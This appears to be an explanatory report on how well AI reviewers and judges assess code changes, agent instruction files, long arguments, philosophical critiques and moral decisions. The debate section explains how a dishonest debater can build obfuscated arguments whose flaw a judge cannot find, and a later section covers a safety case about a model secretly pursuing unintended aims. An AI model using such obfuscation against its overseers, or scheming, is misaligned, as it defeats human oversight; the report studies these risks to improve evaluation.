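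The same project may contain an instruction file for AI coding agents, with lines such as "Never edit anything in the payments folder." Agents act on these lines, so a bad one can do as much damage as bad code. A program can check that the payments folder exists, but it can't run the rule to test whether the shop should have it.

AI reviewers have done much better on code than on instruction files. The best current models find about three-quarters of the security flaws in one collection of code changes that major projects had accepted without noticing the flaws. On instruction files, three AI review products raised fewer than one in 25 of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, though it is unclear from this test how much of the shortfall is because the products were unable to find the problems.

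### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

A change can pass every test and still be unwelcome to a project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge it into the code. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three open-source Python projects judge 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

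The maintainers would have merged only about a third to a half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of their objections concerned style, but in other cases the change didn't fix the problem or broke something else, so the tests had missed real faults. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to validate one particular change, so a different solution may fail. That seems to have been rare here. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change.

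Maintainers' judgements are also an uncertain standard. When METR gave maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68 per cent. Even if 68 per cent is treated as the highest achievable score, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still be rejected. The AI agents had only one attempt, whereas human authors usually revise their work after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

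The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions. Maintainers would probably find more to object to in larger changes. METR's earlier comparison, in 2025, used changes that averaged more than 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one AI model, and METR's own staff reviewed the changes.

Maintainers often accept or reject changes for reasons other than code quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected AI changes and found signs of technical failure in only 35.7 per cent. Another 31.2 per cent were duplicates, abandoned or closed for similar reasons, and the rest had no visible reason. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that projects that had merged at most 40 per cent of their earlier AI changes accepted 33 per cent of AI fixes for slow code, while projects that had merged over 90 per cent accepted 84 per cent.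 Projects that merge more AI changes may receive better ones, but some maintainers don't want AI contributions. Grading an AI reviewer against merge decisions therefore partly tests whether it can predict a project's attitude to AI contributions.

### What AI code reviewers find

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise AI-written code, partly by having people plant bugs for it to find. OpenAI reported that CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. More recent tests use real defects and review comments, but the design of most such tests determines the human score in advance.

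Some benchmarks compare AI reviewers with what human reviewers said, so people score 100 per cent by definition. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned 234 human review comments into tests. An AI reviewer got credit if a coding agent followed its comments and produced code that passed. Four review tools each caught between 20.1 and 32.1 per cent of the human concerns, and together they caught 41.5 per cent. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), none of eight models found more than 31 per cent of the issues that people had flagged.

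In Zhang and colleagues' test, an AI reviewer could flag a problem and still lose credit. In one change, a database field limited names to 200 characters. Claude Code flagged the limit and suggested a higher one, but it scored nothing because the human reviewer had wanted a field type that takes text of any length. The tools also raised many points that the human reviewers hadn't. Zhang and colleagues inspected 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84 per cent of them useful.

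Other tests use defects in changes that a project had already merged. Human reviewers had missed these defects, so they score zero by definition. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 such defects, and the best found about a third. The strongest models in the test were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The models saw the changed lines but couldn't run the code or look up other files.

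*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and let them read the whole project. Its benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 changes that left security flaws in software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. In one, a program had switched to a new way of numbering its tables, but another part of the code still used the old numbers and could open the wrong table. A reviewer who read only the changed lines couldn't have found this flaw. The eight models each found between 32.5 and 78.1 per cent of the flaws, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol found the most. Together, the eight models found all but 23 of the 265.

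Those projects would clearly have benefited from an AI reviewer. But SecPRBench can't show that AI is better than people at security review, because the benchmark excludes flaws that human reviewers caught before merging. In 68 per cent of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained the problem wrongly. A developer who followed up such a report might find the real flaw, or refute the explanation and stop looking.

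These reviewers' false alarms are harder to count. A finding that doesn't match the known flaw in SecPRBench may still be correct, since nobody has listed every flaw in each change. Pereira and colleagues had AI judges rate whether each comment was useful, and the ratings depended heavily on the judge. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 58 per cent of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, while GPT-5.4 rated 98 per cent as useful. Expert developers who labelled a sample of another system's comments weren't very consistent either. Pairs of them agreed on between 48 and 75 per cent of the comments.

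A team can also be satisfied with a reviewer that misses most defects. Three judges rated an average of 78 per cent of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, yet it found only 8.1 per cent of the known defects. Developers seem to notice such gaps. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54 per cent of respondents said that AI review misses important issues at least half the time.

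None of these benchmarks had a second person review the same changes, so they can't show whether a project could hand code review to AI without loss. METR's 68 per cent figure comes closest to a human comparison, but it only measures how often maintainers accept good changes, so it doesn't show how often they catch bad ones. For now, the evidence supports adding an AI reviewer, especially for security, while keeping the human reviewer.

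### The instructions that agents follow

Yang and colleagues (not the SecPRBench team) examined 2,870 changes to instruction files in 2,246 popular projects. Nobody gave the instructions a substantive review in about 72 per cent of these changes. Most came with changes to other files, and reviewers often discussed only the code.

Yang and colleagues collected 1,962 concerns from the changes that people had reviewed properly, and had two people check that each concern was valid. They could test the AI products on 1,912 of them. Each product could read the whole project and the title and description of the change. OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, recovered 3.9 per cent of the concerns, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered 3.2 per cent, and Codex with GPT-5.5 recovered 1.3 per cent. All three together recovered only 6.9 per cent.

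Most of the concerns that all three products missed were substantive. Code authors later acted on 71 per cent of them, compared with 55 per cent of the concerns that at least one product caught. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the 71 per cent is somewhat inflated, because they counted an author's action as one sign that a concern was valid. An author who needs a maintainer's approval may also comply with a request that isn't worth making.

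Yang and colleagues argue that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to judgements that have no external answer key. The products recovered around 5 to 7 per cent of the concerns about checkable matters, such as stale facts and commands that don't run. In the group of concerns about whether an instruction is warranted, the best product recovered 2.2 per cent. But that group combines four kinds of concern, and the separate results look less tidy:

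| What the human reviewer objected to | Concerns | Share recovered by the best product |
|---|---|---|
| Content is out of date | 69 | 7.2% |
| Command, link or path doesn't work | 134 | 6.7% |
| Rule or file shouldn't exist (warrant) | 98 | 5.1% |
| Fact is wrong | 199 | 5.0% |
| Something is missing | 648 | 4.2% |
| Content is in the wrong place (warrant) | 94 | 3.2% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 76 | 2.6% |
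| Content has no practical value (warrant) | 146 | 0.7% |
| Content is aimed at the wrong reader (warrant) | 32 | 0% |
| File, command or practice was invented | 38 | 0% |

Two products recovered 5.1 per cent of the concerns about whether a rule should exist, about the same as the best result on wrong facts. None recovered any concerns about invented content, although a reviewer can often expose an invention just by looking for the file. In one case, the instructions mentioned an old folder that had never existed, and OpenCode praised them for describing the folders correctly.

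In the projects' ordinary reviews, AI reviewers devoted 19.0 per cent of their comments to spelling and formatting, against 2.8 per cent for people. Yet the best product in the test identified only two of the 76 such problems that human reviewers had raised. Language models can surely spot a misspelt word, so the products probably commented on different problems from the ones people picked. That may also explain many of the other misses.

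### Why the blindness may not be structural

Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many of these concerns a second human reviewer would raise, so their study can't distinguish blindness from a difference in attention. In Kim and colleagues' study of scientific papers, a second person raised only about a quarter of the first person's points. Agreement can be even lower in software. *VeeReview* (2026) examined whether each stage of the work had a matching check. When people rated the same 25 changes for that study, their agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

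The study also doesn't report how many comments each product made. A product that makes one comment per change can't recover all of the four or so concerns that people raised. But a low comment count can't fully explain the missed concerns. Codex averaged 1.8 comments per change in Zhang and colleagues' test on code. At that rate, it could have recovered up to 42 per cent of the concerns about instruction files if it had picked the right ones.

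Cursory reviewing probably explains part of Codex's result. Nearly a third of its reviews were under 600 characters, and Yang and colleagues describe these as one-sentence dismissals that never address the instructions. Yang and colleagues used each product's standard review command and don't report trying a prompt that asked whether each rule was necessary. Such a prompt might help, since in Pereira and colleagues' test, asking GPT-5-mini to look again for bugs it had missed raised the share of defects it found from 23.4 to 33.7 per cent.

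Of the 132 concerns that the three products recovered, 105 were each found by only one product. If the products had been approaching a ceiling set by the task, they would have kept finding the same concerns. The small overlap therefore counts against Yang and colleagues' reading of the combined 6.9 per cent as evidence of such a ceiling. Another run or a fourth product would probably have added more. As before, valid findings that no human had raised received no credit.

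One of the study's examples of an AI inventing facts seems to be mistaken. A human reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was the latest version with long-term support, but Codex and Claude Code both said it was Java 25, which Yang and colleagues call an invented version. Java 25 is real and was released with long-term support in September 2025. Presumably the human was right when the change was reviewed, and the models applied later knowledge to an old file. They were wrong to tell the author to update it.

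One problem is structural. An AI agent normally loads a project's instruction file and follows it, so a reviewing agent may start obeying the rules it is supposed to criticise. Yang and colleagues saw this in several cases. But the problem comes from how the products work, and a developer could avoid it by running the reviewer outside the project and giving it the file as a document to assess.

The gap between code and instructions is the strongest evidence for a real weakness, since similar tools found 20 to 32 per cent of human concerns in Zhang and colleagues' test. Part of that gap comes from how Zhang and colleagues selected the concerns. They started with 1,313 comments and kept the 234 they could turn into working tests, which removed most of the vague or personal ones. Even so, a project that relied on these products' standard reviews would have missed many changes that its maintainers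 wanted. It is unknown whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would also miss many with a better prompt.

### Writing down what maintainers know

Maintainers often object to a change because of something they know about the project that isn't in the code. Some of this knowledge is about conventions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a change included a working way to detect whether a program was running on Google's Colab service, but the reviewer asked for a different one to match the rest of the project. No test would fail either way. An AI reviewer could make the same request if the convention were in a style guide, and a careful one could also infer it from similar code.

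A project's purpose can be harder to infer. In the instruction-file study, one author had decided to support only Python 3.12 and to leave graphics processors for later. Codex recommended the opposite on both points. Its advice would have made sense for many projects, but nothing in the code could show that the author had decided against it. A short statement of the project's current aims would settle such cases, as long as the reviewer reads it.

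Writing down the reason for a rule is especially useful. Suppose the web shop banned agents from the payments folder after one of them charged customers twice. An AI reviewer that sees only the ban can't tell whether the shop still needs it. If the file gives the reason, and the shop has since moved its payments to an outside company, the reviewer can point out that the danger has gone. The project's version history might contain the same information, but Yang and colleagues removed it from their test so that the products couldn't look up what happened next.

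In the *Level Up!* survey, 55 per cent of developers already gave AI reviewers instructions specific to their project or team, and 25 per cent fed human review comments back into those instructions. But somebody has to review each new instruction and keep it up to date. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which instruction files raised the cost of running agents by over 20 per cent without significantly improving their success on coding tasks.

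The same kind of experiment could provide a partial answer key for whether a rule is needed. A developer can compare an agent's results on a set of tasks with and without the rule. Testing a single line this way quickly becomes expensive. If a rule raises the success rate from 50 to 52 per cent, detecting the difference reliably takes roughly 10,000 runs with the rule and 10,000 without it. A rule that prevents a rare disaster, like the ban on editing payments, might make no visible difference to the results.

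Other objections can't be written down in advance because nobody has decided the matter yet. When a change to the Quarkus project's instructions told agents to use the onlyIf feature, a maintainer asked whether the project wanted AI systems using it. Once the maintainers agree on an answer, they can record it for an AI reviewer to apply next time. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) notes that acceptance also depends on a contributor's reputation and on how they respond during review. Maintainers may need the contributor's help if the code breaks next year, although these criteria can seem unfair to a newcomer whose code is correct.

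An AI reviewer could tell the web shop's owner that the ban on editing the payments folder has delayed twelve fixes and prevented no known mistakes. The owner would still have to decide how much delay to accept in order to avoid charging customers twice.

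## Long arguments without an answer key

Nobody can test a strategy report by running it, as a developer can with code. Suppose a consultant argues over 80 pages that a city should move its port to deeper water. If the council agrees, it will find out how the new port does, perhaps twenty years later, but not how the old one would have done. So whether trade grows or falls, the council won't know if moving the port was the better choice.

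Experts who read the port report may disagree about whether it succeeds, so their verdicts make a poor answer key. Philosophy, technology forecasts and many safety arguments have the same problem, which makes an AI checker hard to train as well as test. If developers reward the checker for verdicts that people find convincing, it may learn only to sound convincing. Barnes and Christiano warn in *Debate update* (2020) that without a known right answer, almost any training incentive is likely to favour what sounds plausible to the supervisors over what the model believes is best.

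By 2025, the best AI judge was getting close to experts at rating a single objection to a philosophical argument. Finding the flaw in an 80-page report is much harder, and there is little evidence about how well either people or AI systems do it.

### Research that experiments can't settle

Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. He hopes this research will then help automate the rest, which he calls conceptual.

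Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, regardless of the kind of thinking behind it. He points out that relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough but doesn't count as conceptual research, because people could test it. He worries about work more like philosophy or futurism, where evaluation is harder and people's own track record is worse.

One commenter accepted this definition but disagreed that the main question is whether people could test an idea once an AI presented it. The commenter suspected Carlsmith of assuming that if people can verify a conceptual advance when they see one, they can train AI systems to produce more. The objection has some force even for relativity. Einstein completed his general theory in 1915, but astronomers didn't measure the bending of starlight until 1919. Before then, the theory had explained a known anomaly in Mercury's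 orbit, but physicists still had to decide whether that and the arguments for the theory justified an expedition to test it. If an AI system produced a thousand such theories, somebody would have to make that decision for each one.

### One flaw in a hundred steps

Suppose the port report has 100 steps, and its conclusion holds only if every step is true. Exactly one is false. An experienced port engineer is sure that the conclusion is wrong, because she has seen similar moves fail, but she can't say which step is false. She thinks each step is about 99 per cent likely to be true. The council has time to investigate five of them.

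With five checks, the council will find the flaw only 5 per cent of the time. If it initially thought the report was equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, five clean checks would raise the chance that it is sound from 50 to 51 per cent. Fifty clean checks would raise it to 67 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure, the council would have to check 95 steps and find no flaw. The engineer's warning may not help much, because someone who disliked a sound report could also insist that it had a mistake somewhere.

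Barnes and Christiano ran debates about physics questions in which one person defended the right answer and another a wrong one. Even after they added rules against tricks such as evasiveness and ambiguity, dishonest debaters could still build long arguments whose flaw was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A dishonest debater can do this without knowing where the flaw is. She picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends the claim in the same way. If she repeats this often enough, she ends up either defending something true or relying on many false claims that all sound reasonable.

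An AI checker has time to read all 100 steps, but if it wrongly objects to 1 per cent of true steps, it will raise at least one objection to 63 per cent of sound 100-step reports. It may also miss the false step, which even an experienced engineer finds plausible. Some arguments are also too long to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an AI system can reach an answer in a short computation, an argument that a person could judge may have too many steps for the system to produce.

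Honest experts face the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. The engineer is confident because she has seen many ports, and she may not be able to turn that experience into a list of premises.

Spot checks work much better if the conclusion doesn't depend on every step. Suppose the case for moving the port fails only if at least 20 of its 100 steps are false. If it does fail, investigating ten steps at random would expose at least one false step about 90 per cent of the time or more. The council could therefore ask the consultant to show which steps could be false without changing the conclusion.

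Barnes and Christiano's evidence comes from people debating a few physics questions, so it doesn't show how often AI systems would produce such arguments. But training a system to win debates would give it an incentive to produce them.

### Prover-estimator debate

An opponent who has to name the false step will usually lose to an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the opponent only has to say how likely each step is. One AI system, Alice, is the prover, and another, Bob, is the estimator. The debate goes like this:

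1. Alice gives her answer to a question, and Bob gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They split that subclaim in turn, and continue until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

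Alice gains points if Bob's figure is wrong in the direction she named and loses points if it is wrong in the other direction. In the last round, the person's verdict determines whether the figure is wrong and in which direction. In earlier rounds, this depends on whether Bob's figure for a claim is consistent with his figures for its parts. Later rounds count for more, so Bob can't gain by giving false figures early and correcting them later.

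For example, suppose a person could determine whether any single step of the flawed port report is true. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so he gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, but she picks a step and says that 99 per cent is too low. She gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the one where it is false. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never found the flaw.

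Now suppose that all 100 steps are true and Alice knows it, while Bob gives the same figures as before. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.01 on each step, so Alice gains only 0.01 for being right, and the scores barely distinguish a sound argument from a flawed one.

#### The stability assumption

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest Alice can find a stable argument. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. Here ρ is a fixed number, and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

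For the port report, ρ is 100. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being false, and exactly one is always false, the conclusion fails every time. Now suppose the claim is that a majority of 90 studies find that a drug works, and 60 do. Fifteen of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is only 4. A 1 per cent chance of error in each study then leaves at most a 4 per cent chance that the claim is false.

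With stability, the procedure gives two guarantees:

honest Alice's expected score ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

any Alice's average score ≤ c / ρ^(d+1) + η

- d is the number of levels of subclaims.
- c is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly.
- η is a small margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power.

The first guarantee, completeness, is that Alice gets at least this score against any Bob if she answers every question and subclaim correctly and her arguments are stable. The second, soundness, is that for every Alice there is a Bob who can limit her score. If she answers only half the questions correctly, he can hold her to about half of the honest score, so she does best by telling the truth.

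Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more if she splits each claim into only a few parts. Each extra part multiplies the upper limit on his work by more than eight. Splitting the port report in stages doesn't make it stable. Dividing it in two gives a ρ of only 2, but reaching single steps takes seven such divisions, and the factors multiply to 2⁷, or 128.

Soundness holds even for unstable arguments, so Bob can still beat false ones, but the procedure may also reject true ones. Mathematical proofs are a clear example of unstable arguments, since one bad step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use this kind of debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

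In philosophy, the bigger obstacle may be the last round, where the guarantees depend on a person judging a small claim correctly. Splitting an argument about free will into small claims might only isolate the ones that philosophers have always disagreed about.

The result is still theoretical. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method for constructing him requires the right answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him. The guarantees apply to average scores, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to later work.

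An earlier version of the paper, which is about how to catch flawed arguments, had a serious error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. In this case other experts, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, were able to find and fix the error, and they are now co-authors.

### How reviewers attacked a safety case

Human reviewers often attack a long argument by looking for a premise that everything else depends on. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The company says that a model would need both a top human's ability to act stealthily and an awareness of its own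 situation to do this, and that tests indicate Gemini doesn't have both.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. One of their main targets was the premise that severe harm requires stealth. Google DeepMind supports it by arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company. The reviewers looked for cases where somebody had done severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes.

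Google DeepMind could reply that the Knight Capital loss and the CrowdStrike outage were both accidents, whereas its argument concerns deliberate harm. Knight Capital also lost less than $1 billion, the level above which the reviewers count a loss as severe harm. They set that threshold themselves because the safety case doesn't define the term. But the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, so it shows that a single approved change can cause severe harm. A model that could make such a change might not need exceptional stealth to cause that much harm.

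Like the missing fares in the bus memo, these examples are easy to check once somebody has thought of them. An AI checker might have produced them too, but the review wasn't designed to compare people with AI systems.

### How well AI judges rate objections

Researchers have tested whether AI judges can recognise a good objection. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) collects 951 critiques of arguments about subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 for qualities such as clarity, correctness and how much it weakens the argument. The researchers chose this approach because experts who disagree about a conclusion, such as whether utilitarianism is right, can often agree about whether a particular objection works.

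One argument in the collection claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is mistaken because the premise is only about what she believes. A better critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the bad critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9 and praised its precision in a long, fluent explanation.

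The best model tested, GPT-5, came closer to the experts. On 209 critiques that both Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated, GPT-5's ratings differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.208 on a weighted measure of all the qualities, compared with 0.139 for Oesterheld's.

Discussion brought the experts' ratings closer together. Four experts rated the same 52 critiques, two others rated some of these, and the group then spent seven to eight hours meeting to discuss their disagreements. Individual experts differed from the group's eventual average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the meetings and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5 differed from that average by 0.169. The experts had most often disagreed because they had read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique.

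Three large disagreements remained. One concerned a proposal to give every district the same ethnic mix, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and the experts' ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. They disagreed about how far the proposal had already addressed that objection.

An AI judge could also score well on this dataset by recognising a critique's style instead of assessing its quality, because model-written critiques were disproportionately weak and the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that training a model on the experts' ratings mainly improved its ability to spot weak critiques, many of them model-written. The improvement persisted after the researchers had the critiques rewritten, so style can't explain all of it.

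The human advantage in these results may not last. On the same measure, across nearly the whole dataset, GPT-4o from August 2024 differed from the experts by 0.365 and GPT-5 from August 2025 by 0.211. A further improvement about half that size would bring a model level with Oesterheld, and newer models may already have reached that level. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) have since created an index that tracks new models on three tests of conceptual reasoning.

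The dataset will stop being informative once models reach the experts' level. Epoch AI describes a larger version with 1,461 critiques, where the researchers estimate that the highest achievable correlation with the experts' ratings is about 0.85. Beyond that point, nobody can tell from the score whether a model that disagrees with the experts is wrong or has noticed something they missed. The ratings also depend heavily on one person, Cooper, who rated 946 of the original 951 critiques.

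Some conceptual questions do have answers that researchers can use instead. One test in the index covers decisions that reveal something about what similar agents, such as copies of oneself, will do. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and a separate set of 130 about attitudes on which decision theorists disagree. A model that fails the 407 questions shouldn't be trusted on the contested ones, but passing doesn't show that its views on those are right.

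Rating a critique is also easier than finding one. The judge in these tests is given an objection, whereas the engineer who distrusts the port report has no specific objection. Researchers could compare how well people and AI systems find errors by planting a false step in long arguments that experts have already examined closely, and giving both sides the same time to find it.

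## Moral, legal and other value-laden judgements

The experts who rated philosophical objections were looking for flaws in reasoning. Even if a decision has no such flaws, the people it affects may reject it because they weigh the consequences differently.

An AI checker can test the facts behind a value-laden decision, find inconsistencies in it and point out people whose interests it ignores. But there is no source it can consult to find out how much harm to one person should count against harm to another. This limit doesn't by itself mean that a person has to make the whole decision, and the strongest arguments for keeping a person involved have little to do with accuracy.

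### Setting the threshold of a screening test

Suppose a health service screens 10,000 people for a cancer that 100 of them have. The test gives each person a score, and the clinic calls back everyone above a threshold for a biopsy. A committee has to choose between three thresholds:

| Threshold | Cancers missed | Healthy people called back |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 100 |
| 40 | 15 | 500 |
| 20 | 5 | 1,500 |

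These numbers are the factual part of the decision. Researchers can find them by following everyone for a few years and counting who develops cancer. The committee also needs to know how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one cancer. If that number is w, the best threshold is the one with the lowest total:

total harm = healthy people called back + w × cancers missed

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 finds 20 more cancers and calls back 400 more healthy people, or 20 false alarms per extra cancer found. Lowering it again to 20 adds 100 false alarms per extra cancer found. So the committee should choose 60 if w is below 20, 40 if w is between 20 and 100, and 20 if w is above 100.

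No study can measure how many healthy people it is worth frightening with false alarms to avoid one late cancer diagnosis. Researchers can find out how often biopsies cause infections and how many of the missed cancers turn fatal, and these facts may well change a committee member's mind about the trade-off. But two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about it.

An AI checker could still check much of the committee's reasoning. If the committee writes that it would accept 50 false alarms per cancer and then chooses a threshold of 60, the checker can point out that this threshold makes sense only if the committee would accept fewer than 20. It can also compare the decision with the same health service's programme for another cancer. If that programme accepts 90 false alarms per cancer, the committee should either explain the difference, perhaps by showing that its biopsy is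 more dangerous, or reconsider one of the thresholds.

A checker can also look for people the table leaves out. Four hundred extra biopsies may lengthen the queue for patients who already have symptoms. If women with this cancer tend to get lower scores than men, most of the missed cancers could be in women. AI judges have been poor at noticing omissions in other documents, so the committee should ask the checker directly who else the decision affects.

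Surveying patients wouldn't establish a correct value for w either. Suppose half of them would accept 10 false alarms per cancer and the other half 150. The average is 80, which points to a threshold of 40, although every patient surveyed would prefer either 60 or 20. The clinic might be able to let each patient choose a threshold, which would leave the value judgement to the person most affected. It can't do that for effects that patients share, such as longer waiting times.

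Correcting a model's biases raises the same difficulty. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers first have to decide which biases they want a model to keep. One criterion it considers is how well a bias performs in the world. But nobody can say which bias performs well in the screening test without first choosing w.

### Moral verdicts that change with the wording

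Researchers can test moral judgement without an answer key by checking whether a model contradicts itself. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. An earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes a first study with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did.

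In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a tendency the people did not show. The phrasing of a question could therefore change which course these models recommended. If the committee's chair asked one of them whether to lower the threshold, and a colleague asked whether to keep it, both might get a "no".

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Models can also be unreliable when giving medical advice. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which models' clinical recommendations showed cognitive biases that were often larger than those of practising doctors.

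Newer models still have biases of this kind, in different forms. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten frontier models about 1.35 million times, varying the wording, the labels and the order of the possible answers. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means answering "no" both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it. Most of this bias came from a tendency to choose the word "no", and the rest from a tendency to choose whichever answer came last.

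GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on the same measure, at −0.08. But when Huang used neutral labels and balanced their order, Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a pull of 0.42 out of a possible 1. Testing only with reversed yes-or-no questions would have missed this. Claude Opus 5's biases of every kind were small at maximum reasoning.

Huang's results also suggest that the committee should ask a model which threshold it would choose and why, and avoid yes-or-no questions. When the models stated their decisions in free text and a second model recorded which course they had chosen, two families of recording model agreed 99.3 per cent of the time. The recorded decisions also matched the models' own numerical ratings fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.87. Asking this way would measure a model's preference more reliably, but a model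 that consistently set w at 3 would pass every test of this kind, whether or not 3 was the right value.

#### Whether a double "no" is a mistake

Deciding which answers are inconsistent can itself involve a moral view, even though inconsistency looks like a neutral standard. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first scenario, the model must say whether it would have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it anyway, and the model must say whether it would stop him. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in one case and die in the other. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias.

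The rate of omission bias ranged from 6.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, and larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. The researchers had selected scenarios on which AI personas representing five moral philosophies disagreed. On scenarios drawn at random from the full collection, the average rate was about 17 per cent, compared with 30 per cent on the selected ones. None of the eight models tested was among the strongest of 2026.

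Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias, but it answered "yes" to both questions in another 22.7 per cent of pairs, so it gave contradictory answers in 29 per cent of pairs overall. Llama 3.1 70B gave contradictory answers in under 16 per cent. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, though some of the reduction could come from a shift towards acting in both cases.

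In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, a model advises against arranging an operation but would let the same operation go ahead if it were already scheduled. This double "no" is hard to defend because the patient's condition and the risks are identical in both cases. For the deer, someone could answer "no" twice on principle, because she thinks causing a death is different from allowing one, or that the decision is her friend's to make. The researchers' definition rules out that view. A checker that flagged the double "no" would be useful as long as it asked for a reason instead of reporting a mistake.

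### When agreement with people is a fair test

Other researchers compare models' moral answers with people's. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* did this for dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one group or another. It measured how closely models matched established human preferences, such as saving the young over the old or people of high status over people of low status. If the public favours people of high status, a model that ignores status will score as further from human judgement, though many people would call it fairer. A greater distance from the majority therefore doesn't show that a model's moral judgement is worse. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five frontier models and avoids this confusion by reporting "what models do, not what is right".

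Shi and colleagues included questions about values, culture and fairness in their study of people and AI, but they kept only datasets with reliable reference answers, which would exclude the most contested questions.

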